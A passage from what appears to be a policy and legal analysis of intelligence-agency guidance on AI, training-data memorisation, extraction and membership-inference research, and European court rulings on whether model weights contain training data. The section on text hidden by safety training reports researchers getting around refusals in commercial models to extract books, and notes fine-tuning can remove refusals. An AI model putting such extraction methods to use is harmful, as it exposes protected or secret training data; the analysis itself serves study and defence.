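This is also the part of the guidance that an agency could most easily accept. An analyst who asks a fine-tuned model about a named American wants the same thing as one who searches a database for that name, and can record the reason just as easily. An analyst who asks the model to correct a paragraph's grammar isn't looking for information about a person. The lawyers seem to have seen this difference, because they ask agencies to consider what records to keep for prompts "designed to return U.S. person information". Requiring a justification only for those prompts would protect people without giving analysts too much paperwork.

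The retention problem is real but smaller than Feldman suggests, because the five-year limit applies to unevaluated information. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Guidelines Fact Sheet* (2016), the limits are the longest the department may take to evaluate information for permanent retention, after which staff delete it from intelligence databases. If analysts have already evaluated the office's 300 reports and approved them for permanent retention, the limit no longer applies. An agency that wants to train on raw intercepts has a harder task, since evaluating them first may be the work it hoped to avoid.

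Even then, throwing away a fine-tuned model does not mean starting from nothing, because the office still has the model it downloaded. Engineers usually estimate training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token. One pass over the office's 10 million tokens with 7 billion weights therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations,

or about 18 minutes on a single AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the office trained only on reports less than four years old and repeated the training every year, no report would stay in the current weights for more than five years. The real costs lie elsewhere, in testing each new version and in tracking down every copy of the old one. They would also be far higher for a large model trained on billions of intercepted messages.

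Feldman's conclusion that agencies "will be unable to train or fine-tune models internally" is therefore too strong. The guidance places no such conditions on fine-tuning with material that contains no covered information. Defense Llama, which Feldman cites as a model already in use, was trained largely on military doctrine and humanitarian law. An agency that doesn't fine-tune can also use an open-weight model instead of a sealed commercial product. It can examine the weights freely, though it will rarely learn what the developer trained the model on.

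### The claim that good models do not memorise

Much of the argument depends on Feldman's statement that "a properly designed model cannot reproduce specific training records on demand". Feldman qualifies this empirical claim, citing experiments in which models repeated passages from their training data, particularly text that occurred often or had unusual patterns, and conceding that no safeguard is perfect. Researchers have also recovered the text of published books from open-weight models. Intelligence files are full of names and telephone numbers, which are distinctive and may recur across hundreds of reports, so it is risky to assume that a model will forget them.

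The safeguards in the article also differ in what they protect. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect training, changes the weights themselves, while output filters and logs do not. Red-teaming can find a leak but cannot show that there are no others. Feldman cites one promising technique, PrivacyScalpel, which eliminated the leaks of personal details that its developers tested for while keeping more than 99% of the model's usefulness.

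The safe harbour is sound in principle because it makes the agency show what Feldman elsewhere assumes. But Feldman does not specify how many attacks a model must withstand, who should carry them out or how much leakage would disqualify it. Feldman also wants compliance to depend on "what the user sees", so a model with weights full of memorised names could comply if a good filter hid them. That might be adequate for an analyst at a locked-down terminal, but the engineers who maintain the system, and anyone who steals the weights, can run them without the filter.

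Better tests would not answer a further objection, which is that the Attorney General guidelines restrict the use of Americans' information as well as its disclosure. An agency might train a model on thousands of private messages, and the model might learn to pick out people likely to attend a protest. If the model had memorised none of the messages, it would pass Feldman's test, but the agency would still be using them, possibly long after it had to delete them. So privacy restrictions on training data may properly extend to the model even when secrecy restrictions need not.

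### A different test for classified data

On 17 January 2025, two months after releasing the interim guidance, ODNI adopted a separate rule for classified data in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive to all the intelligence agencies. The directive requires each agency's chief AI officer to determine whether a model has "the reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" any classified data it has been exposed to. Neither ISOO's notice nor the Pentagon's cyber guide provides such a test.

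If the answer is yes, staff must give the model's outputs the highest classification and the most restrictive control markings of all the data it has been exposed to, unless a classification guide supports different treatment for a particular output. If the answer is no, they classify the outputs as they would comparable work done without AI. The computers that run the model must have approval for the data it is handling, any data it could reasonably reveal, and any information its capabilities reveal.

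For the office's model, this is the access rule. If the agency found that the model could not reveal the Secret reports, its answers would no longer be marked Secret automatically, and it might be allowed to run on a lower network as long as nobody gave it Secret material there. If the agency found that it could reveal them, the result would be the same as under inheritance. The rule has no condition about intent, so it avoids the weakness of the acquisition test. The standard is still vague. ODNI told its community-wide chief AI officer to develop best practices for judging "reasonable potential", and until agencies share a method, two of them could test the same weights and disagree.

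The same report can therefore fall under both approaches. The agency asks whether the model could reveal a foreign captain's name, but the querying rules apply to prompts whether or not the model could reveal an American's name in the next paragraph. Feldman's safe harbour would bring the second test close to the first. ODNI may have expected more work on the second test, because the directive also orders new guidance on models trained on data that may include Americans' information.

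### Whether the guidance is still in force

The lawyers promised to review the interim guidance every six months, counting from 24 October 2024, when President Biden issued NSM-25, his memorandum on AI and national security. Four reviews were therefore due by the end of October 2026. *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*, a summary written soon after the guidance's release, predicted a revision within the first six months. Feldman found in 2026 that no revision had appeared publicly.

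Only the guidance's title seems to have changed since. In July 2026 the Intelligence Community listed the guidance under its original name on its *AI Ethics* page, but by late November it listed it on its *SI Ethics* page as guidance on "Foundation SI Models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. The State Department extended the term to its own emails, speeches and websites in October, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

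It is unclear whether the interim guidance is still in force. The White House memorandum of June 2026 "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance" but doesn't define "associated guidance". The interim guidance may count, because it took its review schedule from NSM-25 and directs agencies to follow the framework that accompanied that memorandum. But its subject is Executive Order 12333, which remains in force. The interim guidance's presence on the official list doesn't settle the question, because the list also still includes the framework, which was NSM-25's own companion document.

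Even if the guidance has lapsed, the Attorney General guidelines still bind the agencies. But the agencies would lose the lawyers' assurance that buying a model is not collecting its training data, so repeal could also make bought models legally riskier. The June memorandum called for a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the replacement.

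The two documents conflict most directly on sharing. The White House wants customised models available across the national security agencies where possible, and ordered joint exchanges of data and models. The interim guidance does not authorise an agency to give anyone outside it access to a model fine-tuned on information the agency has collected, and any proposal to do so needs separate legal consideration. That provision is not limited to covered information, so even a model trained only on reports about foreign harbours would need separate legal consideration before the office could put it in the exchange.

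## Books recovered from open-weight models

Under ODNI's directive, how a model's answers are marked depends on whether the model could reveal or recreate classified data. Outsiders cannot test this with Secret reports, but they can test it with published books by downloading an open-weight model and comparing its output with the printed text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this for 14 models and 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost in full.

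The researchers treat memorised text as present in the weights, although courts disagree about whether that makes the file a copy under the law. They reason that a downloaded model has no other source of text, so if it reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, the passage must be encoded in the file. This argument holds only if the model could not have produced the same words by chance, so the study includes several checks for chance matches.

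### Scoring a passage

The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of 50 smaller ones:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given everything before it. Anyone with the weights can calculate all 50 factors without generating any text.

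Because the token probabilities are multiplied together, even a confident model gets a low score. If it gives each of 50 correct tokens a 90% probability, the passage scores 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if it scores at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They scored overlapping passages throughout each book, then calculated what share of the book the extracted passages covered.

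Two checks support the threshold. The researchers scored novels from 2025, which appeared after Meta finished training Llama 3.1. In one of them, no passage reached a trillionth of the threshold apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not learned from whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The only passages it could reproduce were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A high score is therefore good evidence that the weights hold the passage, though the model may have learned it from somewhere other than the book.

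### One model, two books

The results varied greatly, even among models trained on Books3. The table shows how much of two novels each model could reproduce, counting only passages that reached the given probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
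| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 96.3% of *Harry Potter* at the study's threshold of 0.1%. The inheritance rule would treat all three models as containing both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, which is clearly wrong for the second novel.

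An average can understate how much a model has memorised of a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. An agency that tested a random sample of its reports might see a similarly low figure and release a model that had memorised one report in full.

The scoring method requires a copy of the book, because half of each passage goes into the prompt, so a thief without a copy of a secret report couldn't use it to read the report. But Cooper and colleagues also recovered the whole of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B by supplying only the book's first few words. The recovered text scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

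### Size, repetition and context

Researchers had known for several years that language models memorise. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) queried GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 outputs that looked memorised. More than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text, and one gave a person's name, address, email, and telephone and fax numbers. Some of the recovered strings each appeared in only one training document, which undermined the common belief that a model forgets anything rare. However, that document may have repeated the string, and OpenAI had run through the training data about 12 times.

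*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured what increases memorisation, using the GPT-Neo family of models, whose training data is public. In a sample that over-represented repeated text, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages a model could complete by about 19 percentage points. Passages that occurred more often in the training data were easier to recover. The largest model could complete 33% of passages from a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% from a prompt of 450.

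The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data, to check that larger models weren't simply better at guessing. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Repetition probably explains much of the gap between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, since websites often quote famous books. It is also a concern for intelligence files, in which the same names recur. How a developer trains a model clearly matters too, though outsiders seldom know the details. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba could reproduce 3.9% and 5.8%.

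### Text hidden by safety training

Developers train commercial models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that memorised text remains in the model after such training. They recovered gigabytes of training data from open models and found a way to make ChatGPT produce training data at 150 times its usual rate.

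Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1, but not for the other two. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk.

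Llama 3.1 405B allows a more direct comparison, because Meta published its weights from both before and after training it to follow instructions. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested both versions on the same books. By their measure, the earlier version reproduced as much as 92% of a book, including an unbroken run of 2,680 words, while the instruction-trained version reproduced 10.5% to 24.5%. After they fine-tuned the instruction-trained version on novels by Haruki Murakami, it reproduced 49.7% to 80.3% of books by other authors. The text of those books could not have come from Murakami's novels, so the model must have retained it from its original training.

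In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that the percentages are unreliable. The measure counts any five-word match, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a capable model could have rebuilt short phrases from the summaries. In 24 of 243 tests, the measure gave coverage of 20% to 51% even though no single answer matched more than 20 words in a row.

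A breakdown in the current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* partly supports this objection. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on one author and tested it on others, 76.6% of the words they counted were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. They also compared books with text the models generated for unrelated books, and found an average overlap of 11.1%, versus 48.5% in their main test. That comparison doesn't resolve the problem with the summaries, because the prompts for the unrelated text described a different book.

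The percentages are therefore best set aside, but the long runs are strong evidence. Cooper accepts that runs of hundreds of words are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier.

Cooper also estimates that the GPT-4o part of the experiment alone cost about $11,500. That is too expensive to be a practical way to pirate novels, but a foreign intelligence service would pay it for one informant's name. An agency should therefore disregard a model's refusals to answer when it classifies the weights, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals. For the same reason, a unit that fine-tunes a model from the Pentagon's shared catalogue could unintentionally cause it to reproduce another unit's reports.

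### How much text fits in the weights

Extraction tests measure what comes out of a model. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a model can hold in the first place. They trained small models on random sequences, which contain no grammar or patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. For each dataset they calculated:

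bits memorised = bits needed to write the data without the model − bits needed with the model's help

The researchers used a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, so a random token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to write down, and a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704. If the model predicts every token with certainty, no further bits are needed to write down the sequence, so the model has memorised all 704. Models that had enough capacity for a small dataset memorised all of it. As the researchers made the datasets larger, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at about 3.6 per weight.

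At that rate, the intelligence office's model with 7 billion weights could hold

7 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 3.15 × 10⁹ bytes, or 3.15 gigabytes.

The office's 10 million tokens of Secret reports, at roughly 40 megabytes, would fill 1.3% of that capacity. A large public model may learn from 15 trillion tokens. At the same four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, about 19,000 times what the model could hold. Morris and colleagues put a dataset of that length at only around 7 terabytes, but that is still more than 2,000 times too large. The weights could therefore hold all of a small secret collection, but not a collection on the scale of the web.

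This is a reason to distrust reassurances based on large public models. A developer can truthfully say that its model has memorised only a tiny fraction of the web, but the office can't rely on a model's limited capacity to stop it from memorising the office's training data.

The estimate is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the capacity experiments had 20 million weights and the office's model is 350 times larger. The rate also depends on the model's design. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the test on another family of models and gets about 0.78 bits per weight. That would reduce the capacity of the office's model to roughly 0.7 gigabytes, which is still 17 times the size of the reports.

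A second limit is that when fine-tuning begins, the weights of the office's model already hold English grammar, general knowledge and whatever web text it memorised. Nobody knows how much capacity is left, or how much of the old material new training would overwrite.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much information adapters, the small add-on files for a model, can store. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, an adapter stored 2 bits for each of its weights, and the true capacity may be higher. At that rate, an adapter with 40 million weights could hold 80 million bits. If the original model already gives each correct token in ordinary reports a probability of one in eight, each token carries only 3 bits of new information. All ten thousand reports then carry 30 million bits, which would fit in the adapter. An office that trains a separate adapter for each compartment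 therefore has good reason to mark each one according to the reports it was trained on, even if the file is small.

Capacity is also only an upper limit on what a model memorises. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so a dataset of 4 million sequences passed through the model about 500 times. The office might make only one pass through its reports, which would leave far less in the weights, though how much less is hard to know in advance. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which tests on smaller models did not reliably predict what a large one would memorise during its original training. The paper proposes a way to predict memorisation before fine-tuning starts, whereas earlier methods required at least some training of the model in question.

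### Telling whether a report was in the training data

A model can also reveal that a document was in its training data without reproducing any of it. The simplest form of membership inference measures the model's loss on the document and treats a low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it.

Suppose a foreign ministry suspects that someone has passed one of its memos to the intelligence office. The ministry already has the memo, so it doesn't need to extract it from the office's model. If its spies obtain the model's weights and the test shows that the model learned from the memo, the ministry knows it has an informant.

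Morris and colleagues found that membership inference was easier than extraction. In some cases it scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, even though they could extract nothing. An agency that tested only for extraction could therefore clear a model that would expose the ministry's informant.

The test becomes much weaker as the training data grows. The same researchers' formula predicts a score of 0.5 for models with at least 100 training tokens per weight, which includes today's large commercial models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known methods on models of up to 1 billion weights. The method did better than guessing, but in practical settings it ranked a training document above an outside one less than 70% of the time.

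The office can take little reassurance from these results, because its fine-tuning dataset is tiny relative to its model, and an attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with the public original.

Even the general subject of the training data may be detectable. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned 50 copies of a Llama model on questions and answers from a public website. The training data for 25 of the copies included politics and government, which the paper treated as the sensitive topic. The researchers could predict which copies had been trained on it by comparing all the copies' answers to the same questions. To use this method, an outsider would have to build other models whose training is known. But if the office's interest in a particular port is itself secret, ordinary-looking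 answers might reveal it.

### Planted strings and repeated text

An agency can prepare for these tests before training by adding invented strings, known as canaries, to the training data. Engineers later check whether the model has memorised them. Because the strings exist nowhere else, the model can't have learned them from the web.

One measure, called exposure, compares the planted string with all the alternatives that the engineers could have planted:

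exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

Suppose the office adds a report about an invented informant with a four-digit code number, which has 10,000 possible values. If the trained model ranks the planted number as the most likely, the exposure is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3. If the model ranks it 5,000th, the exposure is 1, which is what random guessing would typically give.

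*TRAP* (2026) describes a similar technique for medical data. The researchers added a unique made-up patient identifier, such as ZYRA-4927, to each of a set of published case reports and fine-tuned models on them. They measured memorisation of the diagnosis alone, because a score for the whole document can hide the loss of the one detail that matters.

Planted strings show only how well the model memorises similar strings. A test using a code number that appears once is a poor guide to whether the model has memorised a real informant's name that appears in three hundred reports. Planted strings also put false information into a working system, and an analyst might one day receive the invented informant as an answer. The office could avoid that by training a separate test copy with the planted reports and destroying it afterwards.

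Removing repeated text from the training data (deduplication) reduces memorisation. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to perform as well or better.

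Every agency that trains on its own files should deduplicate them, but deduplication doesn't justify a lower marking by itself. Carlini and colleagues found that models still memorised text with only a few duplicates. Deduplication also compares wording, so if three hundred reports describe the same informant in different sentences, the software may keep them all, and the model will then train on the informant's name three hundred times.

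### Why a failed test proves little

Extracting a text from a model shows that the text is in the weights, but failing to extract it may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, using the same weights. An office that ran only the first test would have missed most of the text the model could reproduce.

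In the same study, Cooper and colleagues could not extract long stretches of Coates's book at any prompt length they tried. So testers can distinguish text that a model has retained from text that it probably hasn't, if they vary the conditions enough.

Extraction tests also have to allow for small changes in wording. If a model writes "4 May" where a report has "May 4", an exact-match test misses it, but the output still reveals the date. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted passages as extractable if the output differed from the original by a few tokens. For one model tested on Wikipedia, this raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages that the model would never reproduce exactly had a more than 85% chance of appearing in nearly the same words.

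Testers can also miss a secret by chance, because a model can give a different answer each time. If a secret appears in a fraction p of answers, the probability that testers miss it in M attempts is (1 − p)ᴹ. They need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a secret that appears 1% of the time, and about 3,000 for one that appears 0.1%. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on data containing personal details. Taking only the most likely answer to each prompt exposed 17 distinct items, while sampling 32 answers exposed 165.

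Unlike a thief, the office holds the reports, so it can use long extracts as prompts and calculate the probability of each continuation directly instead of waiting for it to appear. If it can't recover the text across many prompt lengths, even after counting near matches and fine-tuning the model further to remove refusals, that is much stronger evidence that the reports are hard to extract than a few hundred unsuccessful questions in a chat window. This failure doesn't rule out extraction by a method discovered later.

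Researchers require long matches and high thresholds to avoid counting text as memorised when the model produced it by luck. Cooper and colleagues say they deliberately under-count for this reason. That caution is sensible in a lawsuit, but for secrets a missed leak is the more dangerous mistake. An informant's name may be only three or four tokens long, far below the 50-token minimum.

Inan, Ramadan and colleagues (2021), in *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models*, describe a test that suits short secrets better. The Microsoft researchers ran a model through all its training data, collected every run of words it predicted correctly, however short, and counted how many people's data contained each run. A phrase that thousands of people use reveals nothing, but one that occurs in a single person's messages may be private, especially if a public model gives it a low probability.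 The office could instead count how many reports contain each run. The researchers acknowledge that their test could miss a secret that the model produces only in a context absent from the training data.

### Facts in different words

All of these tests check for exact or nearly exact wording. But if an adversary asks which official is passing documents to the office, a correct answer reveals the secret however it is worded, and a test for copied passages may still give the model a score of zero.

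Models store facts as well as sentences. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that they can hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. Picking out one person among the world's 8 billion takes about 33 bits, since 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. At that rate, storing an informant's identity would take the capacity of about 17 of the 7 billion weights in the office's model.

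The office can test for facts by writing questions whose answers appear only in its reports and putting them to both the fine-tuned model and the public original. If the original names the right port 5% of the time and the fine-tuned model 60%, training on the reports almost certainly caused the difference. Writing the questions is hard because a thousand-token report may contain dozens of facts, each of which can be phrased in many ways, and the staff can ask only about those they recognise as sensitive. They are least likely to think of a connection between two reports that nobody has read together.

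## Court and regulator rulings on whether weights contain their training data

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on. The English High Court ruled that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, contain no copies of Getty Images' photographs, while the Munich Regional Court ruled that two OpenAI language models contain copies of German song lyrics. Data protection authorities disagreed in 2024 about whether language models contain personal data. Each of these bodies had to decide what it means for a weights file to contain something, although none was dealing with state secrets.

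### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that OpenAI did not dispute having trained on all nine. GEMA's lawyers asked OpenAI's chatbot for the text of each song, then for its chorus and verses. Without searching the web, the chatbot returned lyrics that were altered in places but clearly recognisable.

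OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers. As a demonstration, its lawyers set the chatbot thirteen riddles, such as the product of six and six or the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, and had it string the answers together. The result was two lines of "Atemlos" interleaved with two lines of "36 Grad". The court thought this helped GEMA, because the riddles dictated almost every word, whereas GEMA had supplied little more than a title.

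A rough count of information supports the court's conclusion that the lyrics came from the weights. A title that picks out one song among 100 million carries log₂ 10⁸, or about 27 bits. Suppose the lyrics run to 250 tokens, and a model that had never seen them would give each correct token a probability of one in eight, or 3 bits. The lyrics then carry 750 bits. With web search off, the remaining 720 or so bits can only have come from the weights. The court instead ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex.

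The court then had to decide whether lyrics held this way are a reproduction. Under German law, a reproduction is any physical fixation that lets people perceive the work, directly or with technical aids. OpenAI said its parameters only reflect relationships among words, learned from all the training data. The court replied that the mechanism doesn't matter if the lyrics can be retrieved. An MP3 file discards much of a recording and is still a copy, and some JPEG files scatter a picture's information throughout the file. GEMA therefore didn't have to show which weights held which song. The court added that a copy exists even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters.

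OpenAI also relied on an exception for copying works to analyse them by computer. The court accepted that this covers assembling the training data, but not copies that stay in the finished model. OpenAI had called the repetition of training data a "rare bug". The court answered that an accidental copy serves no analysis, and that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and refused it a six-month transition period.

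The facts support the ruling well, because OpenAI had trained on the lyrics and its model reproduced them in response to simple questions. Under the court's definition, a text is memorised only when the parameters take it over completely, rather than just draw information from it. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that training on a text always leaves a copy of it.

OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). On 31 July 2026, the same Munich chamber applied its reasoning to sound and ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, an American music generator. It was again undisputed that Suno had trained on the six songs at issue. Suno's system cut audio into segments of 10 to 50 milliseconds and deliberately discarded detail, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The court held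 that the model still contained copies, and that they were in Germany because Suno kept the model on servers there to serve German users. The judgment was not yet enforceable when JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* covered it.

### Getty's photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused the British company Stability AI of scraping millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. *AI sued by image library for intellectual property infringement in training models* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) puts the number of visual items at about 12.3 million. Much of the case was dropped before judgment. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, explains that Getty had trouble proving that any training had taken place in the United Kingdom and withdrew its main copying claim during the trial.

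Getty's remaining claim concerned imports. British law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", and an imported article can be one if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. The rule is meant to stop people from copying works abroad and bringing the copies into the country. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy.

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice held that an article need not be a physical object, so a weights file can be one. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she also found that people in the United Kingdom had imported the file by downloading it, and that Stability would have known, or had reason to know, if it was an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy. Training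 on Getty's pictures altered the weights, but she concluded that at the end of training "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and don't store one, in a passage that the law firm Wiggin (2025) reproduces.

The court never had to test that last statement because Getty did not claim that the model stored copies of its works, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability* reports that Stability's expert compared the size of one training dataset, about 220 terabytes, with that of the weights, 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset is some 64,000 times larger, so the weights can't hold all of it, but they could still hold a few thousand pictures. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes recovering about a hundred training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion after generating 175 million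 pictures. The trial did not address whether any of Getty's images could be recovered.

Stable Diffusion had certainly retained something of Getty's, because some of its pictures carried the watermarks "GETTY IMAGES" or "ISTOCK". The judge found that a limited number of these pictures infringed Getty's trade marks. A watermark appears in much the same form on a great many pictures, and such repetition makes memorisation likely. An agency that trains a model on its own reports should expect the model to learn its letterheads and code words in the same way, even if the model retains none of the reports in full.

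The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because no British court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* shows that the case had reached the Court of Appeal by November 2026, and no ruling seems to have followed yet. Getty is arguing for a version of the inheritance rule, under which the weights are tainted by how Stability made them, whatever they now contain. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* suggests that if the appeal succeeds, weights could count as an infringing copy whenever a developer has trained a model overseas on protected works without permission.

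### How far the two courts disagree

*German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, says the Suno ruling directly contradicts the English one. The courts' language does conflict. The English judge called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" the model had learned, while the Munich court treated the same description from OpenAI as irrelevant.

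The results are easier to reconcile because the courts had different facts before them. Both asked whether the weights hold a copy, and neither thought that training on a work was enough to make them one. GEMA had pages of chatbot answers to compare with the original lyrics, while Getty had conceded that the weights in its case held no copy. The English judgment is therefore not a finding that image models don't memorise, since nobody at the trial argued that they do.

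The type of model also matters. A large language model is likely to learn song lyrics because they are short and many websites repeat them word for word, whereas most photographs in an image model's training set of billions appear only a few times.

A real conflict would arise if an English court heard GEMA's evidence or saw a Getty photograph that Stable Diffusion could reproduce. Under the English judgment, a court could still find that such a photograph is in the weights. But because the judgment requires storage, a judge might demand an identifiable record in the file, which the Munich court said was unnecessary. The Munich court has the better argument, because a compressed archive contains a particular sentence even though nobody can point to the bytes that hold it.

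The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of this question for Germany, because the reproduction right comes from an EU directive. One of the court's advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini models infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such liability would not by itself establish whether the weights contain the training data.

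### Is a model a copy or a machine for making copies?

The Munich court twice cited *The Files are in the Computer*, an article by A. Feder Cooper, who also led the book experiments, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell. They argue from American law, which defines a copy as an object in which someone has fixed a work by any method, and from which a person or machine can reproduce it. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data if it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece, and that the model is then itself a copy. On their view, the file contains the memorised work even while it sits unused on a disk, and the output users later get from the model is evidence of this.

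The most serious alternative is OpenAI's argument in Munich that a model is a process. On this view, the model computes probabilities, and text exists only once someone supplies a prompt and a program uses those probabilities to pick tokens. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible sentence. If being able to produce a text counted as containing it, every model would contain every book, including those not yet written.

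This is a good argument against a careless definition of memorisation, but it fails against Cooper and Grimmelmann's, because the pianist has to supply the song. Unlike GEMA's questions, the riddles in the Munich case also required the user to supply the content.

A stronger objection concerns consequences. If weights are a copy of nine songs, every download of the file is also a copy, even when the person downloading it only wants help with grammar. Nobody can remove the songs and pass on the rest, just as an official can't portion-mark the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that some models are copies but don't conclude that all such models are illegal. In American law, that depends on further questions, mainly whether the copying was fair use. Copyright law can define a copy broadly because it can still excuse the copying at a second stage.

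Classification has no such stage. Once the intelligence office in the earlier example accepts that its weights contain a Secret report, it must mark them Secret, however little of the file the report occupies. An official who applies the Munich court's reasoning should also require evidence, as the court did, that the weights contain the material. Otherwise, the weights will in effect inherit the classification of their training data.

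### Personal data: Hamburg and the European board

Hamburg's data protection authority said in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that large language models store no personal data, which is nearly the opposite of the view the Munich court later adopted. It concluded that merely storing a model is therefore not "processing" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under this view, people cannot ask a company to correct or erase information about them in the model itself, but they can still exercise those rights over what users type in and what the system answers, which is close to the output rule.

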